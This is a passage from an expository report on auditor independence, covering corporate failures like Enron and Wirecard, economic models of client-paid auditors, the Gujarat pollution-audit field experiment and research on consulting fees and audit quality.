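Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, less than ten months after its auditor, Andersen, gave it a clean opinion. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit, so its partners had a lot to lose by objecting to the accounts. Krishnan and Visvanathan found in 2009 that earnings management, the manipulation of reported profits, was more pronounced among clients of Andersen's Houston office than among those of its main rivals in the city. Andersen's clients nationwide looked no worse than other firms' clients, so the problem may have been limited to Houston. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with first exposing Enron.

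The auditor's mistake was more basic at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had given it clean opinions for years. Auditors learn early in their training to confirm a bank balance with the bank, but according to the *Financial Times*, EY went more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to keep there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

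KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, and the bank failed two weeks later. Its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its entire equity, but accounting rules allowed it to value them at cost as long as it meant to hold them until they matured. The notes gave their market value. The bank could probably have survived if its depositors had stayed, but on 9 March they tried to withdraw $42 billion. KPMG's opinion may well have met auditing standards, but it would still have misled a depositor who took it to mean that the bank was safe.

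Auditors usually answer this criticism by pointing out that an opinion is not a forecast. They add that a warning can cause the failure it describes by frightening lenders and customers. Geiger and colleagues also report this fear. Both arguments are strong for Silicon Valley Bank. Few people would leave money above the insured limit in a bank whose auditor doubted it would last the year, so a going-concern warning in February might have started the run.

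These arguments are weaker in other cases. At Enron and Wirecard the accounts themselves were false, and seeing that did not require a forecast. Auditors also have to warn when they have substantial doubt about a company's coming year, which is a judgment about the future even if it isn't a prediction. It is hard to see why they had no such doubt about the 19 British companies that had losses and more debts than assets. Most American companies that receive a warning are still in business a year later, so a warning rarely causes failure by itself, though it may have done so at some companies that would otherwise have recovered. When an auditor keeps quiet to protect a struggling client, the suppliers and lenders who continue to give it credit bear the risk.

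Famous cases can show how an audit goes wrong, but not how often it happens. People remember Enron's clean opinion because the company collapsed, while few remember the clean opinions of companies that survived. Even among failures, the famous ones are unusual. According to ABI's article, 12 of the 20 largest bankruptcies in US history up to that time were in 2001 and 2002, and all 12 companies had unqualified opinions on their latest accounts. Auditors warned about nearly half of the bankrupt companies in Ryu and Clifton's much larger sample, so the 12 are a poor guide to how often auditors see a failure coming. Auditors may even have warned about some of the 12, because an unqualified opinion can include a warning.

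## Economic models of the client-paid auditor

An auditor who signs a clean opinion on bad accounts has either missed the problem or found it and kept quiet. Records of bankruptcies and frauds rarely show which. The difference matters for reform because better training and more testing won't help if the auditor already knows about the problem.

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, built both possibilities into a definition of audit quality in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote it as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. That is:

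audit quality = chance of finding a breach × chance of reporting it once found

An auditor that finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 40%. DeAngelo was defining quality as the market perceives it, hence the words "market assessed". If readers believe this auditor reports everything it finds, they will put its quality at 80%, and its clean opinions will be comfort documents.

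### Start-up costs and low first fees

A second DeAngelo paper from the same year concerns the chance that an auditor reports a problem. She assumed that auditors have a lot to learn about a new client, so the first audit costs more than later ones. A rival would also face that first-year cost, so the existing auditor can charge more than its own costs without losing the client. The quasi-rent is the amount by which the yearly fee exceeds the costs the auditor would avoid by dropping the client.

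Auditors bidding for a new client know that the winner will earn this surplus for years, so they compete by charging less for the first audit. If the surplus is $200,000 a year for the ten years after the first audit, it is worth about $1.23 million today at an interest rate of 10%. If the first audit costs $3 million, competition should push the first fee down to about $1.77 million. The winner recovers its loss on that audit only if the client stays.

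When an auditor finds a problem, the client can put pressure on it by threatening to take away the future surplus. The loss from a low first-year fee may look suspicious, but it doesn't add to that pressure because it is already in the past. A ban on low first fees would leave the future surplus in place and let the auditor keep more of it as profit.

Simunic and Stein considered the argument mechanistic and pointed out that nobody had shown empirically that auditors' learning costs were significant. This is a fair objection to the theory of audit fees, but it matters less for the theory of auditor honesty, which requires only that the auditor earn some surplus from keeping the client. A company's reluctance to explain its business to a new auditor could also produce that surplus.

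### When it pays to report

Now the auditor has found a material problem, and the managers refuse to correct it. Reporting it may cost the auditor this client. Hiding it may cost much more, but only if someone finds out. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *d*, the chance that the client will dismiss the auditor for reporting, beyond any chance that it would have left anyway
- *V*, the present value of the quasi-rent from this client
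- *c*, the chance of being caught hiding the problem
- *L*, the loss if caught, including other clients, fines and damages

An auditor who cares only about money compares the two expected losses and reports the problem if

*c* × *L* > *d* × *V*

With the $1.23 million surplus and a 50% chance of dismissal, reporting has an expected cost of about $614,000. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the loss if caught must exceed about $12.3 million, or ten times what the client is worth. The threshold moves a long way when any of the inputs changes:

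| Case | Loss if caught must exceed |
|---|---|
| Base example | $12.3 million |
| Chance of being caught is 20% | $3.1 million |
| Chance of dismissal is 10% | $2.5 million |
| Surplus lasts three more years instead of ten | $5.0 million |
| Surplus is $1 million a year | $61 million |

A 5% chance of the auditor being caught is plausible. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one in three corporate frauds is detected, and someone must then show that the auditor knew. If that happens in 15% of detected cases, the auditor's overall chance of being caught is about 5%.

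DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest, because a firm that is caught protecting one client may lose the others. Their combined quasi-rents serve as a "collateral bond". The reporting condition shows how many clients this takes. Assume that every client is worth *V*, that the firm has *n* other clients, and that a share *s* of them would leave after a scandal. If the firm has nothing else to lose, *L* equals *s* × *n* × *V*. The *V* on each side cancels out, and the firm reports if

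*n* > *d* ÷ (*c* × *s*)

In the base example, the firm needs more than 10 other clients if all of them would leave, and more than 100 if only one in ten would. If the client is worth ten times the average, the firm needs ten times as many others. Making all audits more profitable wouldn't help, since the costs of losing this client and of losing the others would rise by the same proportion.

One weakness of this argument is that it treats the firm as a single decision-maker. A partner whose career depends on one big client has few others to lose, and most of the harm from a scandal falls on colleagues. Andersen had many other large clients to lose, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it should have been very careful with Enron. But its partners in Houston may have weighed their own potential losses rather than the firm's.

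Simunic and Stein also found the connection between an audit firm's bond and its chance of discovering a breach "very vague". A firm with a lot to lose has good reason to report the breaches it finds. It could also have a reason not to look for them, because it is hard to prove that an auditor hid a breach it never discovered.

### What a good reputation is worth

In *The Market for Liars*, McLennan and Park (2003) doubt that competition and reputation can coexist so easily. Their model has two groups of auditors with the same skills. Lenders trust one group and expect the other to take bribes, which in practice might be consulting contracts. An auditor's lie about a client is discovered only if the client fails, because an investigation then reveals the client's true condition. An auditor who is caught lying has to leave the industry.

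The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor will accept is therefore the chance that the client fails multiplied by the present value of the auditor's future fees. Audits cost nothing to perform in the model, so the whole fee is profit. If an auditor earns $1 million a year and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, its future fees are worth $9 million today. If a bad client fails half the time, this auditor will refuse any bribe below $4.5 million. If the annual fee were $400,000, a bribe of $1.8 million would be enough.

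In this model, auditors' honesty depends on high profits, which depend on keeping other auditors out of the trusted group. An outsider can't join even by refusing every bribe. DeAngelo's model has no such barrier. If the trusted group grows, its fees eventually fall, and past a certain size its members can no longer be relied on to refuse bribes. This is an awkward result for a competition authority, since new entrants who lowered audit fees might also lower the bribe needed to buy a dishonest opinion.

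The barrier is a strong assumption, because some auditors presumably build better reputations over time. Early evidence on whether the big firms charged more was also mixed. Simunic and Stein cite one study of 397 US audits that found no significant difference between the prices of big and smaller firms, and another of 136 Australian companies that found the big firms charged significantly more.

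Auditors also have a reputation among clients, who may not want a strict auditor. Bolten and Crockett, in *How independent are the independent auditors*, observe that auditors competing for business will not want to be known as hardliners who routinely qualify their opinions. A reputation for strictness attracts clients only if it gets them something they want, such as cheaper loans. In McLennan and Park's model, companies that expect to be in good shape pay extra for a reputable auditor, and weaker companies choose other auditors.

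### Opinion shopping and trusting readers

A company that dislikes its auditor's view can look for another auditor, a practice known as opinion shopping. Siew Hong Teoh analysed auditor switches and dismissal threats in a 1992 model. Opinion shopping can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a company's bad accounts. If the company can try three auditors, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the accounts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real auditors examine the same records under the same rules, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the company will gain less from opinion shopping.

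The possibility of shopping also affects auditors who never lose a client. Dismissing an auditor is pointless if the next one will report the same problem, but a single lenient competitor can make the threat of dismissal believable to many other auditors. The threat is limited because changing auditor is expensive for the client, due to the same start-up costs that create the quasi-rent, and because investors in a listed company can see the change and wonder why.

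Investors in rated bonds often can't see any shopping. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a market in which a bond's issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the conflict of interest. Others, whom the model calls "trusting", take ratings at face value. An agency that knowingly overrates a bond gets caught only if the bond defaults, so it inflates the rating whenever

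fee > chance that the bond is bad × chance that a bad bond defaults × value of the agency's reputation

How much the issuer will pay for an inflated rating depends on how many investors are trusting. For example, an issuer might make $21 million by selling a bond unrated, or $34 million with a good rating that every investor believes. If 90% of investors are trusting, an inflated rating brings in $30.6 million, so the issuer will pay up to $9.6 million for it. If 70% are trusting, it brings in $23.8 million, and the issuer will pay up to $2.8 million. An agency with an expected reputation loss of $7.6 million would inflate the rating in the first case and tell the truth in the second. Sophisticated investors refuse to buy at the inflated price, so the trusting ones bear the losses.

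Concern for its reputation does least to keep a rating agency honest when failures are rare. In a boom fewer bonds default, so a dishonest agency is less likely to be found out, and investors have less reason to check for themselves. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the American housing boom.

In the model, inflated ratings make the market less efficient than it would be with no ratings. Competition can make this worse, because an issuer with two agencies to choose from has two chances of a good rating. When agencies are honest in both the one-agency and the two-agency market, investors do better with one agency.

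Bolton and colleagues also used their model to examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main rating agencies, under which issuers would pay in advance, regardless of the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones unless a rule requires them to publish every rating they pay for. An agency paid in advance has little reason to spend money on accuracy, so a regulator would need to oversee its methods as well.

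Auditors already get their fee whatever they conclude, and a listed company can't leave the audit opinion out of its annual report. But the client still decides whether to hire the auditor again, so the quasi-rent (the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client) creates some of the same incentive as a fee that depends on the result. ACCA's survey also suggests that many readers take audit opinions on trust, which gives companies little reason to pay for a stricter auditor.

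### Bias without a decision to lie

In all these models, the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, argues that most bad audits result from unconscious bias instead. People tend to discount facts that contradict the conclusion they want and accept supporting facts uncritically, without noticing that they are doing it. The trade publication CFO summarised their view as being that the danger comes from accountants who fully intend to do things right.

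Many of the numbers in a company's accounts are estimates. For example, a company might expect to lose $10 million on customers who won't pay their bills, while a neutral reader of the files would say $14 million. Its auditor treats any error above $3 million as material. Hoping to keep the client, the auditor gives it the benefit of the doubt on a few cases and arrives at $12 million. That is only $2 million more than the company's estimate, so the auditor issues a clean opinion. The auditor never weighs the risk of being caught against the value of the client, because the auditor believes there is nothing to hide.

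Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe a process of "moral seduction" in which professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become. If so, auditors' sincere belief in their own independence is poor evidence of it. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the American accountants' institute had acknowledged the pressures on auditors but maintained that they could still be independent enough for readers to rely on them.

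The dispute matters for penalties. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* criticises the usual definition of the problem as intentional corruption, because it implies that moral appeals or threats of sanctions can solve it. DeAngelo's formula supports this criticism. If bias reduces the share of breaches an auditor recognises from 80% to 50%, even a penalty that stops all deliberate concealment can't raise audit quality above 50%.

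Penalties may still help against bias, because a court or regulator can punish carelessness as well as lying. An audit firm that fears a penalty for carelessness might have a second team estimate the unpaid bills without seeing the client's figure, which could reduce the bias even if the first team never noticed it.

### How to tell the accounts apart

If auditors decide what to report by weighing their own gains and losses, they should report more problems when the penalty for concealment rises and when annoying the client can no longer hurt them, as in the last year of a fixed term. Their private estimates should be more accurate than their signed opinions. They should also be willing to hide a glaring error if the client is valuable enough and the risk is low enough.

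If auditors are unconsciously biased, their private estimates should be about as wrong as their public ones, even when they are paid for accuracy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, report this pattern in experiments. The distortion should also be greatest where the evidence leaves the most room for judgment.

It is hard to tell which account explains Wirecard. EY went years without asking the Singapore bank directly whether it held the company's money, although the answer was a matter of fact rather than judgment. An auditor who trusted the client might not have seen the need to ask, and a calculating one might have preferred not to know. A missed fraud is therefore weak evidence for one account over the other.

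Both accounts predict that audits will improve if someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor. A calculating auditor would no longer lose income by reporting a problem, and a well-meaning one would have less reason to hope there was none. The accounts differ on how much penalties for concealment can achieve while the client still pays.

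## Experiments that change who pays the auditor

In 2009, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, began an experiment in which companies no longer chose or paid their auditors. These auditors measured smoke and waste water instead of checking accounts, so a second team could repeat the measurements and find out whether the auditors had told the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

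### How plants bought pollution audits

The Gujarat High Court ordered pollution audits by outside firms in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and filed a yearly report with the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report.

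Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Most auditors would have lost money on a full audit, so they were presumably skipping some measurements. The regulator barely looked at the reports because it considered them useless for enforcement. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

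### The new system

The researchers started with 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that appeared to need an audit. They randomly assigned half to a new audit system and left the others to hire auditors as before. They later dropped plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria in both groups. That left 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one.

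In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. They also sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They called these repeats back-checks.

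In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, scoring each one on how far its readings were from the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the regulator never saw the results. The researchers picked many of these plants because their auditors also worked in the new system, so the figures may not be exactly typical of the old market.

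### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat allows a boiler chimney to emit up to 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants met this limit and that 73% had emissions between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The back-checks did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if it had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or the regulator setting a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only hiding violations would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, but one who never took a sample might well write down a number just under the limit for every plant.

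The pattern was similar across all eight air and water pollutants that the researchers analysed:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If the back-checks were right and auditors never reported a compliant plant as a violator, auditors missed or hid 65% of violations in the old system and 14% in the new one. In the old system, a reading that an auditor reported as compliant had a 66% chance of being compliant, only ten points above the 56% for all readings. In the new system, the chance was 92%. The regulator did not believe the old reports, but they would have given false comfort to anyone who did.

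The new system didn't end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the plants that filed to resemble the whole sample, the estimated fall in false reports was 19 points instead of 23.

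Some firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain this difference within firms. These firms evidently could report violations when they had reason to. The evidence favours deliberate misreporting over unconscious bias, because an auditor might unknowingly favour a client when making an estimate, but could hardly invent a chimney reading without noticing.

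### The effect on pollution

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured emissions, including at plants that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. Most of the cut was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

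A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only at plants the regulator was likely to punish severely. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

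Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the estimate leaves out some of the cost of cutting pollution.

### Which part of the new system worked

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the same plants were subject to several changes from the start. Three of these each made honest reporting more attractive to an auditor who cares only about money. Random assignment stopped plants from dismissing their auditors. Back-checks raised the chance of being caught. The higher fee meant that an auditor who was caught and lost its certificate would lose better-paid work.

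The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably have failed on their own. Auditors paid from a pool but still chosen by the plants would have had the same reason to be lenient. Auditors assigned at random but never checked could have kept the fee without doing the work, or taken a bribe. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the new fee raised its income by only 21,000.

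Back-checks could explain most of the experiment's results, so the experiment doesn't prove that clients shouldn't pay their auditors. In a tentative analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system if one of the firms' clients had recently been back-checked. They think these firms had realised that someone might check their old-system work too.

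There is more evidence on the pay for accuracy because it started a year after the other three parts. Auditors in the new system reported more pollution than those in the old system from the start, so the first three parts worked without it. Their reported readings fell gradually during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up. When the accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system.

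The jump suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but it is weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers didn't withhold the accuracy pay from a random group of auditors. At about the same time, they also reassigned auditors to plants for the new year and showed each auditor how the scoring formula applied to its first-year readings. Some auditors may have become more careful simply because they learned that their readings were being scored.

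### Gujarat after the experiment

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the experiment, court approval took until 2015, and the regulator then introduced only random assignment and fixed fees. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price. As of 2019, officials still reviewed the reports themselves instead of having anyone repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have left out back-checks because it lacked money or staff, or because of the influence of existing auditors.

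Random assignment continued, and Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) records an order that the regulator would allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization". Gujarat has therefore run something like the missing experiment, with assigned auditors and fixed fees but no back-checks. Without back-checks, it is hard to tell whether the auditors are honest.

The nearest thing to a check is a 2022 review in *Other important issues*, by India's national audit office (CAG). It covered audit reports on 26 plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19, and found that the auditors' air readings didn't match those from the regulator's inspections and automatic monitors. The review doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatch, and pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatch is only a warning sign. The 26 plants also included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the small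 textile factories in the experiment. CAG's main complaints were that most reports lacked figures for total emissions and that the public could not see any of the reports. It concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme was defeated.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of Gujarat's model but had not adopted it by 2019. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules also allow audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself, and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

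A new agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, but the rules do not list back-checks among its duties. State pollution boards would struggle to do back-checks, since nearly half of their posts were vacant in March 2025.

### Laboratory experiments on auditor bias

In Gujarat, the researchers could compare an auditor's report with the truth but not with what the auditor believed. In their 2010 experiments, Moore and colleagues tried to separate what auditors report from what they believe. Participants acted as auditor for either the buyer or the seller of a company, read about the company and estimated its value. Each gave a public estimate and a private one, and the researchers paid them to be objective in the private one. Both estimates favoured the side the participant had been assigned. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased estimates.

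Pay for accuracy seems to have worked better in Gujarat than in this experiment, but the tasks were different enough to explain that. A pollution auditor can earn a bonus by taking the sample and writing down the result. Someone who sincerely overvalues a company can't correct the error as easily, because the figure already seems right to them. However, laboratory payments are small, and a professional with much more to lose might look harder for mistakes.

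Social pressure can also weaken the bias. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, participants playing auditors showed a bias in their own favour, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that pressed members to conform to group goals. This counts against the claim by Bazerman and his colleagues that client-paid auditors cannot be objective. The result is less reassuring if the group's main goal is to keep its clients, as it may have been in Andersen's Houston office.

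Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested changing who hires the auditor, without the other changes made in Gujarat. Participants traded in an experimental market where either managers or investors could hire and fire auditors. The researchers could measure violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible in a real audit. Auditors committed fewer violations when investors did the hiring and firing.

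This result supports the idea that the choice of auditor matters by itself, although the experiment's setup would be hard to copy exactly. The investors in the experiment had a clear interest in an honest report and could act on it. Shareholders of a large company are scattered, and most would have little reason to spend time choosing an auditor.

### Disclosing the conflict

A simpler reform is to leave the client in charge of the auditor and tell readers about the auditor's conflict of interest. US regulators took this approach when they required companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for other services, such as consulting. The American accountants' institute objected that investors might wrongly conclude that an auditor with large consulting fees was biased.

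*Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) tested this objection in experimental markets. Disclosing fees made prices less accurate when the fees misled investors about the auditor's independence. The accountants were therefore partly right, but so were their critics, because fees can make an auditor look either less or more independent than it is. For example, an auditor with no consulting fees may look independent but still be desperate to keep the audit.

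Disclosure may also change the auditor's behaviour. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore warned in 2002 that disclosure could make auditors more biased and that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict they know about. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both ideas in 2005. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed the coins' value with help from advisers who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about this incentive. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up worse off than those who didn't know.

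The warning may have made advisers feel free to exaggerate, and a warning could have the same effect on anyone, including auditors. Advisers may also have expected guessers to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. This second explanation applies less to auditors, who can't make a clean opinion any stronger to offset a reader's scepticism.

### How far the results carry over

The laboratory studies show that these effects can occur, but give little evidence of how large they are in real audits. Participants often play for small sums over an hour or two, and many are students. They have no licence to lose and no partners to answer to. They also lack the years of working with one client that might make a real auditor more loyal to it. A real audit could therefore be either more or less biased than a laboratory one.

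The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence about working auditors, because real audit firms wrote reports that could lead to a plant's closure. Its main limitation is that it lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

The auditors were also measuring physical quantities. A back-check on a chimney takes a day and gives a number that is hard to dispute. Parts of a financial audit are similar, such as confirming that a bank holds a client's cash, and a back-check of that would probably have exposed Wirecard. But a second auditor who disagrees about how many customers will pay their bills only adds another opinion. Tests of an AI model are easy to repeat if the developer keeps the exact version, but a judgment about whether the developer's managers take safety seriously is harder to repeat.

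Financial auditors also need longer to get to know a client than pollution auditors do, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors assigned to check company accounts might need terms of more than a year.

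## Company records on fees, auditor switching and hiring

Researchers can rarely repeat a financial audit the way the Gujarat team repeated pollution readings, so they look for signs of favouritism in companies' accounts, audit fees, audit opinions and changes of auditor. These records cover thousands of real audits, but the auditors were not assigned at random, and the records don't directly measure audit quality.

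### Three measures of audit quality

A restatement is the most direct sign of a bad audit, because the company has admitted that an auditor passed false figures. But an error leads to a restatement only if someone finds it. According to PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), about 3% of companies a year made serious restatements from 2005 to 2024. About 29% of those companies had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies. These averages imply a serious restatement rate of about 7.9% after a change of auditor and 2.4% otherwise. New auditors may be finding their predecessors' mistakes, or companies with bad accounts may change auditor more often.

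Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, treat the low restatement rate as evidence that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. They compare it with the 5% audit risk that auditors commonly accept, and estimate that the market value lost around serious restatements averages about 0.025% of the market a year. However, the restatement rate counts only errors that were discovered. If two in three errors stayed hidden, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for fraud, a 3% restatement rate would mean a 9% error rate.

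Abnormal accruals are profit that neither cash nor normal business activity explains. Suppose a company reports a profit of $50 million but takes in only $30 million in cash from its operations. The other $20 million is accruals, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. If a statistical model of the industry predicts accruals of $12 million, the remaining $8 million is abnormal. Managers may have inflated the profit with the auditor's consent, or the company may have won a big order in December, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

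Going-concern opinions reflect the auditor's judgment more directly, since the auditor decides whether to give one. But they are informative mainly about companies in financial trouble. Researchers also often assume that an auditor who gives more of these warnings is better, even though some warnings are unnecessary.

Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* compared 15 academic measures with confidential results from audit firms' internal reviews and PCAOB inspections. Only three of the measures, including restatements, were significantly related to both. In an earlier version of the study, inspectors were more likely to find faults in audits that ended with a going-concern opinion. Some auditors may issue these opinions to protect themselves from blame.

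Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2020), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, checked popular measures against the audit failings alleged in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits. Restatements did best, but the test probably overstates how well they work, because regulators and lawyers often start looking for audit failings after a company restates.

### The dispute over consulting fees

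In February 2001, US companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for services other than audits. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson collected the disclosures 3,074 nonfinancial companies made over the next four months. The SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients bought such services. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, more than 95% of these companies did, and the services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

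Frankel and colleagues found in 2002 that companies with high consulting fees were less likely to fall just short of analysts' profit forecasts and more likely to match them or beat them by one cent a share. When companies were ranked by consulting's share of total fees, moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter raised a typical company's chance of landing in that range by 8%. Companies that bought more consulting also had larger abnormal accruals. But consulting fees were unrelated to whether companies reported slightly more profit than the year before, another target managers might have. Nelson suggested that investors at the time cared more about forecasts than about beating the previous year's profit.

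Three prominent replies mostly found no evidence of harm. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined profit forecasts and accruals. They adjusted the accruals for performance, because unusually profitable or unprofitable companies tend to have unusual accruals even if nobody manipulates them. After this adjustment, companies with high consulting fees no longer had larger profit-raising accruals. Ashbaugh and colleagues also found no link between consulting fees and meeting profit forecasts.

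DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or the total. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, using fee data from before companies had to publish it. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work, two services that worried regulators. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services tended to have fewer restatements, although higher fees for a miscellaneous group of other services were associated with more.

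How researchers measure fees also matters. A company that pays $100,000 for consulting and $100,000 for its audit has the same fee ratio as one that pays $10 million for each, but its auditor has far less money to lose. A high ratio can also result from a low audit fee. Frankel and colleagues found fewer signs of manipulated profits where audit fees were higher, so part of their result may reflect less thorough audits rather than auditors going easy on clients that buy consulting.

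All of these findings could be correct. An auditor might let a valued client report one more cent of profit, within what accounting rules allow, yet refuse to keep quiet about a looming bankruptcy. Few people would notice the extra cent, but creditors of a bankrupt company will ask why its auditor gave no warning.

Later studies have found harm in some settings. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* (Biswas, Griffin and Lont, 2025) found that higher consulting fees reduced the share of going-concern opinions around 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to tighten American audit rules after Enron. This conflicts with DeFond and colleagues' result for much the same period. Biswas and colleagues grouped companies to reduce measurement error, which might have uncovered an effect that the earlier method missed. Restatements were also higher around 2002, but the trends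 since then are consistent with better audits.

In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with larger consulting fees gave distressed clients fewer going-concern warnings. Fewer warnings could mean more missed failures, fewer false alarms or both. Other researchers totaled fees for whole audit offices and estimate that audit quality falls when consulting provides about a quarter of an office's fees from its audit clients, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows*. An office that concentrates on consulting might neglect its audits even if it isn't trying to please any particular client.

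The evidence therefore supports limits on consulting better than it supports the claim that each extra dollar of fees makes an opinion more lenient. It also shows little about the effect of client payment itself, because every company in these studies paid its auditor. Researchers have had to look outside auditing to see what happens when someone other than the client pays.

### A rating agency that changed its payer

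Bond investors used to pay the American rating agencies Moody's and S&P for their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

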